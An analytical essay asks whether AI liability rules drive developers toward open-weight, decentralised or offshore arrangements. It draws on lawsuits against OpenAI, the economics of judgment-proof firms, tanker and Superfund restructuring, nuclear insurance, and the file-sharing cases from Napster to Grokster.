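# Whether liability rules push AI development toward decentralised, unaccountable architectures

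## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Liability rules determine who pays when somebody suffers harm. In common-law countries, many of them belong to tort law, the largely judge-made body of law under which an injured person can sue for damages. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains their appeal for governing artificial intelligence. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers before it releases a system. The obvious defendant is the central developer, meaning the identifiable company that trains a model and controls its release or hosting.

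The same expectation might instead lead a developer to avoid liability without taking more care. It could publish its model for anyone to run, spread the training over computers that many people own, or move the work to a country where plaintiffs cannot easily sue. If enough developers did so, the harm would continue and courts would find nobody to hold liable for it.

Lawsuits against OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, over a mass shooting in Canada are a current example of this choice. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town in British Columbia, six of them at a school. *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the company had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence. OpenAI has said it considered alerting the police but did not, Fortune (2026)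 reported in March, when the parents of a wounded girl sued. The attacker opened a new account. Victims and their families filed seven complaints in San Francisco in April, and another 30 suits had followed by September. That month, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) put the total number of consumer harm and wrongful death cases against the company above 50.

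Much of the Tumbler Ridge case depends on what OpenAI knew from conversations that ran through its own servers. The complaint, as quoted in Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, alleges that company leaders feared one warning to the police would set a precedent obliging them to report every user whom the safety team caught planning violence. A developer in that position can keep hosting the model and monitor it more closely, move abroad, or withdraw the product. It can also publish the model, after which the conversations run on other people's machines and it sees none of them. OpenAI chose closer monitoring, and told OPB that it had strengthened its safeguards, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate suit over a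 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. A company that had only published a model could argue much more convincingly that it could not have known.

### Forms of liability

Negligence is causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian is negligent if he was reading a text message, but not if he was driving carefully. Courts keep the inquiry fairly narrow. As LawAI points out, they do not ask whether the trip was worth the risk to other people, or whether a lighter car would have served as well.

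Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Noema gives the standard examples of keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite. A blasting contractor pays for the neighbour's cracked wall however carefully its crew laid the charge. Product liability combines negligence and strict liability. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product, but whether software in general counts as one remains open. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

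Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits, and it has two forms. Contributory liability applies to a party that helps or encourages the wrong. For example, Newsday reports that one of the Tumbler Ridge families accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attacker. Vicarious liability applies to a party that can supervise the wrongdoer and profits directly from the wrong. A familiar example is an employer who has to pay when a courier knocks somebody down while making deliveries.

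### Dispersed is not the same as unaccountable

An AI model consists largely of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can monitor conversations, suspend users and correct faults. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer "open-weight" to "open source" because many developers publish weights but withhold the training data or the full code. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, treat openness as a spectrum.

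A developer cannot undo the publication of a model's weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how users can copy the weights, host them independently or train them further into a derivative model, without the publisher seeing any of it. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

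Training can also be dispersed, and two ways of doing this often share a name. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, reserve "distributed" for training across several distant sites under one coordinating organisation, which is how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5. Developers do this mostly to get enough electricity, since the largest runs in 2025 already drew well over 100 megawatts and few single sites can supply much more. "Decentralised" training uses computers that many owners contribute, ideally with no central coordinator. INTELLECT-1, a model from the start-up Prime Intellect, is an example, though its training was not fully decentralised. As of mid-2025, Kryś and colleagues had found no training protocol that was.

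For the purposes of liability, an architecture is unaccountable when no identifiable, solvent and reachable party can change or stop the system. None of these arrangements is unaccountable merely because it is spread out, since a company that trains one model across ten data centres still owns all ten. Solvency matters because a judgment-proof company, one with too few reachable assets to pay damages, has less to fear from a lawsuit. An essay in Lawfare lists this among the reasons AI firms underinvest in safety. Reachability depends on geography and law. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could cross a border and sue OpenAI in San Francisco. Offshoring, which means moving the company, the training or the servers to a country where a claim is harder to bring or enforce, would close off that kind of route.

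| Arrangement | Example | Who can change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | ChatGPT | OpenAI, for all users at once |
| Distributed training | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, at every site |
| Open-weight model | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Whoever runs each copy; OpenAI cannot recall any |
| Decentralised training with a coordinator | INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, while it coordinates the run |
| Decentralised training with no coordinator | None as of mid-2025 | No single party |

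Open weights are an awkward case because the company liable for a model may be unable to stop it. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under its own name in August 2025, and a court could order it to pay for a careless release but not to retrieve the copies. Only whoever runs a copy can stop it, and a bank running one on its own servers is easier to find than an anonymous user abroad. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that versions become hard to trace once they spread, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it unclear who should answer when somebody modifies such a model for harmful purposes. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the publishing software Drupal, proposes dividing the burden by decision. The developer would answer for testing and release, the business that builds a product for the permissions it grants,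 and the user for deliberate misuse.

### The claim in five steps

The argument that liability drives AI into unaccountable forms is a chain, and it fails if any link fails.

1. Developers expect to face liability for harm that their models cause or enable.
2. That liability falls more lightly on the dispersed form than on the centralised one.
3. Dispersal is technically feasible and affordable.
4. Developers choose it in order to reduce their liability.
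5. Capability then moves to the dispersed form, so that the most powerful systems, or at least dangerous ones, end up beyond the reach of the law.

Developers can expect to face liability even without a new statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort as ambient, meaning that it applies unless a law says otherwise. Lawsuits have made it hard for companies that host chatbots to ignore. Expectations differ, however, and Ramakrishnan reports that some people in the industry believe developers should bear no liability for misuse. A developer who is confident of bearing no such liability has no reason to decentralise to avoid it.

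Lawyers disagree about how much liability a developer would escape by releasing its model for others to run. Vicarious liability would largely disappear. Ramakrishnan argues that a model running on somebody else's computer no longer acts on its developer's behalf, just as a young person trained by a charity does not act for the charity in a later job. Product liability covers commercial sale and distribution, so it almost certainly does not apply to a release with no commercial purpose, and only arguably applies to one that serves a business strategy. Negligence would still apply unless judges create an exception, because a developer that uploads a model without testing whether it encourages self-harm has failed to take care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, sees no ground for an exception and compares the idea to the discredited doctrine that charities could not be sued.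 Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also rejects special treatment.

Negligence law could arguably burden developers who publish model weights more than those who don't. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that developers can always apply stronger safety policies to closed models than to open ones, so a plaintiff's lawyer could present every open release as a decision to forgo those policies. However, LawAI describes the negligence inquiry as narrow. If judges treated the decision to publish weights like the decision to drive a heavy car, they would examine how the developer tested the model but not the decision to publish.

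The most contested case is when a third party removes a model's safeguards and then does harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that the original developer should always pay, and warns that such claims might make open development financially prohibitive. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) would place liability first on the business that adapts an open model for a particular use. That rule would make publishing a model comparatively safe for its developer, and so create a real incentive to decentralise. Several American states have instead considered widening developers' liability when others misuse or modify their models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* predicts that such reforms would discourage open development. Whether liability encourages or discourages decentralisation, and how strongly, therefore depends on how legislators and judges draft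 the rule.

Some routes are much more feasible than others. Publishing weights is technically simple, but it lets competitors sell access to the same model. Decentralised training had reached models of about ten billion parameters by mid-2025, but these did worse on standard tests than conventionally trained models of similar size.

Open-weight models have come close enough to the best closed models in capability to matter. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. On one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. Kryś and colleagues point out that governments still have some control over downloaded models, because running one at scale takes specialised computers,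 typically in large data centres, where a government can intervene.

### Other responses and rival causes

Dispersal is only one way a developer can respond to liability, and several of the others favour centralisation. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) lists ways to demonstrate due care: assess risks thoroughly, take precautions, cut back the riskiest activity and keep the ability to limit harm after release. The last of these favours hosting the model, and a cautious legal department might well recommend tighter closure. A developer can also insure itself, although Ramakrishnan doubts that insurers can price the enormous range of possible misuses. If compliance and insurance are expensive enough, small firms stay out. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) accepts that liability would create new barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect the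 industry to produce natural monopolies regardless.

A company may leave a market, or leave part of one by removing a feature. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) raises the possibility that developers will respond to defamation claims by building systems that say nothing about people. It also notes that where a claim requires proof that the company knew of a danger or recklessly disregarded it, the company may prefer not to inquire into what its model says. Ramakrishnan likewise expects liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A company that avoids this knowledge becomes harder to hold responsible without decentralising anything, so a search limited to open weights and foreign servers would miss it.

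Developers also have reasons to disperse that are unrelated to liability. One is cost, since power shortages push training across several sites and open models are cheap for start-ups to build on. Another is competition, since a company can give away a model to sell related products or to weaken a rival. Kryś and colleagues also describe a democratic ideology behind decentralised training, whose supporters want collectively owned models as a counterweight to the largest technology companies. National policy matters as well. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, combines the commercial case with the argument that whoever supplies the models others build on will supply the world's AI infrastructure. Investors have an interest in making this argument, but the motive it describes is plausible.

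### What would count as evidence

Companies seldom announce that they have redesigned a product to avoid being sued. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how European rules influence AI companies elsewhere, found that outsiders cannot easily observe how firms respond to liability, and that there was little evidence on whether European liability rules had changed company behaviour. The lack of a visible effect is therefore only weak evidence that there is none, and tests of the cases need to use indirect signs.

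Timing is the easiest test to apply. A developer that dispersed before anyone credibly threatened it with liability had some other reason, but dispersing after such a threat is far from proof that liability was the cause. The release of gpt-oss-120b came about seven months before the first Tumbler Ridge suit, so those suits cannot explain it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI published the weights of its first language model, GPT-1, and that since 2023 the numbers of open-weight models and of their creators have grown faster than the closed equivalents. That growth coincides with rising legal pressure, but equally with falling costs and Chinese competition. A developer can also act on a lawsuit that it only expects.

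Stated motives are useful evidence if one considers the audience. A company has an interest in threatening to leave when it is fighting a bill, and in praising openness when it is accused of evasion. Design documents from before the dispute and internal messages that surface in litigation deserve more weight than such statements.

The most demanding and informative test is to compare developers who face different liability risks. If fear of damages drives the release of weights, developers with large assets and American customers should turn to open weights more than similar developers whom American plaintiffs can hardly reach. If both groups release weights equally, something else explains the releases. Researchers can also compare a single company's behaviour before and after a court ruling, or its treatment of two products when a rule covers only one. Developers who are otherwise alike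 are hard to find. A laboratory in Hangzhou differs from one in San Francisco in its exposure to American juries, but also in the chips it can buy and in what its government wants.

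## What liability did to the structure of hazardous industries, 1967 to 2021

Companies that ship oil, expose workers to carcinogens or bury toxic waste have faced large damages claims for decades, so economists can compare similar firms under different liability rules. Most of their studies start from a theory about firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts from the fact that a court cannot collect more than a defendant has. Someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. The victim bears the remaining $70,000, and the injurer has no financial reason to consider it.

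One consequence is too little care. Suppose, with invented figures, that this person runs a business with a 10% chance of causing the accident, and that a $2,000 safety device would cut the chance to 5%. The device is worth buying because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. But it saves the owner only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so under strict liability the owner does not buy it. In Shavell's notation, the efficient level of care x minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and ℓ is the loss. An injurer who is indifferent to risk and has assets y below ℓ instead minimises x + p(x)y. Care therefore rises with assets, and an injurer whose assets are low enough takes none.

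The other consequence is too much risky activity. If the business earns $6,000 before these costs, nobody should run it, because even with the device it costs society $7,000. The owner opens anyway because he expects to pay only $3,000 in damages. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Negligence reduces the first problem because a careful defendant owes nothing. The $2,000 device now saves the owner the full $3,000 in expected damages, so it becomes worth buying. A poorly funded AI laboratory therefore has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability. But negligence does not discourage excessive activity, because a careful business pays for none of the harm it still causes.

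Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem either. If the owner with $30,000 bought full cover of $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that others would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that below a certain level of assets, even a cautious injurer buys no cover.

### Choosing a structure

Shavell's model takes a firm's assets as given, but a firm that expects lawsuits can also arrange to have fewer assets within reach. A simple formula describes that choice. The firm picks the structure with the highest value of

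profit − p × min(D, A)

where p is the chance that a court holds it liable, D the damages and A its reachable assets. The term min(D, A) means whichever of the two is smaller.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary AI developer, with all sums in millions of dollars. The last four columns show how much the developer can expect to keep at different levels of damages.

| Structure | Profit | p | A | D = 100 | D = 510 | D = 700 | D = 1,000 |
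|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 90 | 49 | 30 | 0 |
| Offshore shell company | 50 | 0.05 | 20 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Open release | 30 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 25 | 4.5 | −5 | −20 |
| Open release, exempt from liability | 30 | 0 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Hosting yields 100 − 0.1D. The shell can pay at most 20, so its expected liability is capped at 1, which leaves it 49. The shell is more profitable than hosting only when D exceeds 510. Below that, moving offshore loses more profit than it saves in damages.

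Under the ordinary rule, open release is never the most profitable choice. It halves the chance of liability but leaves all the developer's assets exposed and gives up 70 of profit. The saving of 0.05D would reach 70 only if damages (D) were 1,400, which is more than the developer could pay. Drafters of recent AI liability bills have had to consider exempting open release. With an exemption, the developer keeps 30 regardless of damages and prefers publishing to hosting once D exceeds 700. A shell would still be more profitable, so the exemption would change the behaviour only of developers who cannot or will not use one.

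Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who are not caught (a low p in the formula) from those who cannot pay (a low A), which earlier writers had treated as one group. Almost all of the shell's advantage here comes from its low assets. With assets of 1,000, it would only draw level with hosting, at D = 1,000, whereas with a p of 0.10 and assets of 20, it would overtake hosting at D = 520. One real defendant that was hard to reach was the offshore company behind the file-sharing service Kazaa.

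The developer could also stay where it is and take more care. Suppose spending 15 on safety halves its own chance of liability to 0.05. Careful hosting then beats careless hosting once D passes 300, and beats the shell until D reaches 720. As damages rise, this developer first takes more care and later moves offshore. The theory allows both reactions, so only evidence from real industries can show which is more common.

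### Moving dangerous work to smaller firms

Occupational disease gives employers an unusually good chance to escape liability, because a worker who inhales a carcinogen may fall ill decades later, after a small employer has closed. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that large firms therefore hand the most dangerous stages of production to small ones. They tested this with a regression analysis of small firms entering the American economy between 1967 and 1980, and linked the entry of small corporations in risky sectors to a change in liability rules in the early 1970s. They concluded that the wish to evade liability had caused "roughly a 20 percent increase in the number of small corporations" (quoted in Brooks 2002, *Liability and Organizational Choice*).

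That is a large effect, but a count of new small firms does not show where their work came from. A large company may have closed a hazardous process and hired a new firm to do it, or the new firm may have had no connection to any large company. The federal government also began regulating workplace safety in the early 1970s. If lawsuits and regulation affected the same industries, it would be hard to separate the fear of lawsuits from the cost of regulation in a regression.

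Other research supports part of the argument. Brooks cites a study by Jay Barney and colleagues, who found that firms facing liability for employees' exposure to hazardous materials were more likely to split production among separate companies. James Rebitzer found that large petrochemical companies commonly contracted out the training and supervision of some workers, although the companies were often better placed to do it themselves. Employer liability rules encouraged them to use contractors.

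In *Growing Out of Trouble?*, Gormley and Matsa (2011) reached a contrary result for much the same hazard. When scientists identified new carcinogens to which a firm's workers had been exposed, the firm tended to buy large, unrelated businesses, especially if its balance sheet was weak. A firm that grows this way may put more assets within reach of a court, which is the opposite of the judgment-proof strategy.

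### Why oil companies kept their tankers

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the federal limit on liability and let states set their own rules. Brooks counts 20 coastal states that placed no limit on corporate liability. The tanker owners' association INTERTANKO warned that responsible carriers would leave and that companies with one ship and few other assets would replace them. Several newspapers and President George H. W. Bush voiced similar fears.

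Brooks used shipping records from the Army Corps of Engineers to test the prediction. From 1982 to 1989, roughly the 20 largest oil companies carried between 27% and 29% of the crude oil that moved by water within the United States. Their share rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and stayed above 60% through 1996. The tonnage they carried more than doubled in 1990, although total shipments fell slightly. In the United Kingdom, where liability rules had not changed, the large companies' domestic shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the year after.

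Brooks explains this with vicarious liability, using a numerical example. An activity is worth 100 unless there is an accident, which makes it worthless and causes damage of 1,000. High care costs 10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident; low care costs 2 and leaves a 2% chance. A solvent firm doing the work itself chooses high care and expects a profit of 79. A contractor with assets of only 500 chooses low care, and the two companies together expect 86, so the firm contracts out.

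Now let q be the chance that a court makes the firm pay whatever the contractor cannot. The joint profit from contracting out falls to 86 − 10q, and the firm does better to keep the work once q exceeds 0.7. If damages double to 2,000, the threshold falls to about 0.57. Larger damages can therefore discourage contracting out, because the firm may have to pay for the harm a careless contractor causes. In the AI example, an even chance that a court would make the parent pay what its shell could not would raise the damages at which the shell becomes more profitable than hosting from 510 to about 673.

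The timing in the study is puzzling because the large companies' share more than doubled for 1990 as a whole, although President Bush did not sign the act until August. Their share of American tanker capacity stayed at 30% or 31% through 1991 and had reached only 34% in 1993. Companies may have anticipated the law and started operating ships that others owned, but such an abrupt jump could also reflect a change in who reported as the operator. Brooks acknowledges that the size of damages and the reach of vicarious liability rose together, so the data cannot show how much each contributed.

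Brooks also counted each company's subsidiaries as part of the company. After 1990 many oil companies moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that did not identify the parent. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, although Exxon denied that it changed the name to avoid liability, and Texaco took its name off 31 tankers. The companies had not handed their oil to independent carriers too poor to pay for a spill, but some had put another legal barrier between a spill and their own assets. A test based only on who operates the ships would miss that kind of restructuring.

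Threats to leave did not reliably predict what companies did. Shell and the French company Elf Aquitaine announced that they would stay away from American ports, but both kept chartering ships there. The insurance clubs that covered about 97% of tanker owners threatened to refuse cover on American routes, but in 1991 they instead imposed a small surcharge of 32 cents per registered ton for each voyage. The United States was the largest market for shipped oil, and few companies could afford to abandon it.

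### Pollution behind the corporate veil

Companies commonly use subsidiaries to limit liability, since a parent company does not normally pay its subsidiary's debts. Lawyers call this separation the corporate veil. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied how stronger protection for parent companies affects pollution.

The 1980 Superfund statute lets the federal government charge polluters for cleaning up toxic sites. The average cleanup costs $43 million, and some cost far more than the subsidiary responsible owns. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when its parent company had to pay the rest. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to, while others required abuse of the corporate form, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent was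 liable only if ordinary company law allowed a court to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal status, or if the parent itself had run the polluting facility.

The ruling changed the law in some regions and left it much as it was in others. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using emissions that the plants of 6,953 parent companies reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic releases into the ground rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. Investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15% to 17%, while output and employment did not measurably change. The extra pollution apparently came from less care, as Shavell's theory predicts, rather than more activity.

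Several checks make it more likely that liability was the cause. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which makes a regional economic shock a less likely explanation. Releases into air and water, which Superfund mostly does not cover, showed no clear change. The effect was concentrated among subsidiaries with poor credit records, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling.

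These percentages need some caution because nearly 85% of the observations recorded no ground emissions, and the estimates describe changes in a logarithm of emissions relative to its average. They do not mean that the plants buried 5% to 9% more waste by weight. The study also took existing subsidiaries as given, so it shows that a protected structure weakens care, but not that companies create such structures to escape liability.

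Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer in a corporate group was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions. The layers might have made managers less careful, or companies might have put their dirtiest plants behind more layers. The association alone cannot establish which happened, but either would be a form of escape from liability.

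### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

A nuclear accident can cause damage far above most firms' assets, but the liability rules for nuclear power make those assets matter less. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a plant strictly liable for an accident and generally protect everyone else from claims, an arrangement called channelling. They also require the operator to hold insurance or other financial security up to a set amount. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 reaches a similar result by requiring the operator to carry insurance that also covers its suppliers.

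These rules block the main ways to avoid liability. An operator cannot shift liability by giving dangerous work to a contractor with no money, because victims claim against the operator no matter who made the mistake. It also gains much less from keeping its own assets low, because the insurer pays the claims and charges the operator a premium for the risk. In the AI example, a shell that had to insure against damages of up to 1,000 would pay a fair premium of 0.05D, and would then earn less than hosting would at every level of damages below 1,000.

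The insurance requirement works because regulators can enforce it. A reactor needs a licence, stands in one place and takes years to build, so regulators can stop an uninsured operator before it starts. A developer abroad can publish an AI model's weights within hours, and no regulator can then recall them.

Even with ships, which have to enter a port, enforcement depended on how the rules were written. The 1990 oil act required tanker operators to prove that they could pay much larger claims, but a ship with a new operator could apply under the old, weaker standard for up to three more years. Brooks reports that the Coast Guard received 615 new applications in December 1994, compared with about 124 in a normal month.

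Compulsory insurance can also make accidents more likely. If insurers can observe how careful a firm is, they charge careless firms more, so firms still have a reason to take care. If they cannot, a firm pays the same premium whatever it does. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance, the company might pay for better staff training to protect its $200 million, but with full cover it may not bother unless the insurer can check the training. This would be a serious problem for AI if insurers could not tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one.

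Minimum asset requirements may also undesirably exclude parties with few assets from the market, as Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In the earlier paper, he gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars in losses but whose expected losses are only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could comfortably pay the expected losses.

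Channelling gives a reactor designer less financial reason to find faults in the design, because victims cannot sue the designer. In return for bearing all the liability, operators have usually had it limited. The international rules on oil tankers similarly placed strict but limited liability on the ship's owner. Michael Faure, a professor of environmental law, writes that the Amoco Cadiz spill off Brittany in 1978 showed the limits were too low to compensate the victims. A limit also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, because the operator pays no damages for harm beyond it, just as Shavell's injurer with $30,000 pays nothing for harm beyond that sum.

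## File-sharing design under the Napster and Aimster rulings, 1984 to 2004

Around 2000, programmers found that software could help millions of people copy music with nobody in charge of the copying, whereas an oil company cannot ship oil without somebody in charge of a tanker. The programmers worked under a rule that the Supreme Court had written for video recorders in 1984.

### Sony and the gatekeepers

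Two film studios sued Sony because people used its Betamax recorder to copy films and television programmes. In 1984 the US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Miles (2004), in *In re Aimster & MGM, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, traces the reasoning to patent law, which protects the sale of ordinary goods even if someone might use them to infringe a patent. For instance, the holder of a patent on exercising a cat with a beam of light has no control over the sale of torches. The Court gave the same protection to copying equipment that is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Recording a programme to watch later was lawful, and that use alone was enough to protect Sony, although its customers also built up libraries of copied programmes.

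Sony had no control over its recorders after selling them, and the Court did not ask whether Sony should have designed them differently. Posner (2003), in *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation*, pointed out that Sony could have left out the fast-forward function or let broadcasters block recording. According to Giblin (2012), in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities*, the Court also used "contributory" and "vicarious" interchangeably, so later judges had to work out whether the ruling protected against both kinds of liability.

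Wu (2003), in *When Code Isn't Law*, argues that copyright law depended on gatekeepers, intermediaries whom the law targets because they can block the misconduct of many users. Publishers and record manufacturers played this role for copyright, as doctors do for prescription drugs. Copyright owners therefore rarely needed to pursue the public, and Wu found hardly any case before 1990 in which an owner had enforced copyright against an individual for copying at home. This worked only as long as mass distribution required a business. Once a home computer was enough, owners had to find a new gatekeeper or sue listeners one at a time, which Posner, quoting the law professor Randal Picker, called "a teaspoon solution to an ocean problem".

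### One song search through four designs

In the late 1990s record companies fought online copying by having music files removed from websites, which left searchers with pages of dead links. Shawn Fanning, a college student, released Napster in June 1999 to get round this problem. Judge Aspen's 2002 trial court opinion in *In Re Aimster Copyright Litigation* used the example of a user who wants Paula Cole's "I Don't Want to Wait".

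Napster left songs on its users' computers and kept an index of them on its own servers. When a user searched for a song, a server listed the people online who had it and helped the two computers connect. The song then passed directly from one to the other. Napster could see the names of files and who offered them, but its software checked only the files' format. It could also block any user. The central index barely slowed users down, because Napster added servers as its audience grew, but it made them depend entirely on one company. When Napster switched off its servers on 1 July 2001, users could no longer search for songs.

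Aimster, founded by John Deep, also had a central server, but it encrypted everything that passed between users. It ran on AOL's instant-messaging service, which let people fetch files only from contacts they already knew. Aimster made every one of its users a contact of every other. When a user searched for a song, Aimster's server searched the shared files of people who were online and listed up to 500 users who had it. One of those users' computers then sent a copy.

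Deep said Aimster could not know who was exchanging files or what they exchanged. The record companies replied that Aimster kept a central database of available files, and Aspen lacked the evidence to settle the point. Aimster could exclude users, since it threatened in its terms of service to cut off repeat infringers. Because the search remained central, encryption probably did not slow users much. If a download broke off, the software resumed it from another user's copy.

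FastTrack, a protocol (a set of rules for how computers on a network communicate), moved the index onto users' machines. Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis commissioned it for their program Kazaa and licensed it to the companies behind two other programs, Grokster and Morpheus. The software selected computers with fast connections as "supernodes" without notifying their owners. A search for the Cole song went to a supernode, which handled searches for a group of users roughly as Napster's servers had for everyone.

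Wu reports that FastTrack still had a central server to register users and log them in, but the companies held no index of songs. Grokster and Morpheus could not suspend a user's account either. Someone could still shut out all of a company's users at once, as happened to Morpheus in February 2002 over a licensing dispute. Searches were fast, but users with good computers carried most of the traffic, and researchers at Hewlett-Packard found that many Kazaa users were sharing every file on their machines without realising it.

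Early Gnutella had no central index, and every computer had the same role. The user's machine sent a query to its neighbours, they passed it to theirs, and any computer that had the song replied. Suppose, for illustration, that each computer has four neighbours and a query travels five steps. The first machine sends four messages, each recipient forwards the query to its three other neighbours, and so on, for a total of 4 + 12 + 36 + 108 + 324 = 484 messages. On Napster, the same search took one query to a server whose index covered far more songs.

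Nobody ran the Gnutella network, so no provider could see a search or stop a download. A website could at most stop offering the software. But this decentralised design handled traffic badly, and in late July 2000 the network became overloaded and remained unusable for more than a month. It also had no way to discourage users from downloading files without sharing any. Wu cites a study from 2000 in which almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of computers supplied nearly half of all responses.

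### What the Napster ruling attached liability to

Eighteen record companies sued Napster in December 1999. In July 2000, a federal trial court ordered Napster to stop the infringement, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, suspended the order while it considered the case. In February 2001, the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the trial court's reasoning.

Napster was contributorily liable only if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Ninth Circuit read Sony as limiting only the knowledge requirement, so judges could not presume that Napster knew of infringement merely because its technology made infringement possible. But the record companies had sent Napster lists of thousands of specific files, and users could still download them, so the company actually knew. It contributed by supplying the "site and facilities", the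 court's term for the servers that ran the searches and connected users.

The judges also expected the record companies to prove vicarious liability. As the University of Oregon's *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services* explains, they concluded that Napster could supervise its users because it had the technical ability to block them, though it rarely did. They found a financial interest because free music was increasing Napster's audience.

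The court required Napster to monitor only as far as its system allowed. The software did not read the contents of songs, so Napster had to search only its index, and it could have escaped vicarious liability by policing that index as fully as possible. A company with no index would apparently have had nothing to police. Giblin cites the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who concluded that Napster would probably have escaped liability if it had written the software and handed the servers to someone else.

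The table shows which part of Napster satisfied each legal element, and what happened when later designers removed that part.

| Legal element | Component of Napster | Later change | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Index of file names, together with the record companies' notices | Aimster encrypted exchanges | Seventh Circuit, 2003: deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge |
| Knowledge | The same | Grokster and Morpheus held no index | Ninth Circuit, 2004: no knowledge at a time when they could act on it |
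| Material contribution | Servers that ran searches and connected users | Users' own computers did this work | Ninth Circuit, 2004: the users supplied the network |
| Ability to supervise | Accounts that Napster could close | No accounts that the companies could suspend | Ninth Circuit, 2004: no supervisory relationship |

The table omits financial interest because designers mostly left it unchanged. Kazaa, Grokster and Morpheus still relied on advertising revenue, so they still profited from a large audience. A company that could no longer supervise its users could keep that profit without becoming vicariously liable.

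### Encryption as wilful blindness

Deep removed much less than the FastTrack companies did. In February 2001 he told the Washington Post that Aimster resembled a video recorder, whose manufacturer does not know what people copy. He relied on Sony to argue that encryption would prevent the company from having actual knowledge of infringement, and that Aimster's lawful uses would prevent a court from presuming it.

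Aspen rejected this in 2002 and ordered Aimster to stop. The Internet Law Treatise's *In Re Aimster Copyright Litig* summarises the ruling as finding that Aimster had at least constructive knowledge of the infringement, meaning that it should have known, even though encryption concealed each transfer. The evidence included a tutorial on Aimster's website that taught people to share files and used copyrighted songs as its examples. Deep said he had not known what was in the tutorial, a claim Aspen called "simply unbelievable".

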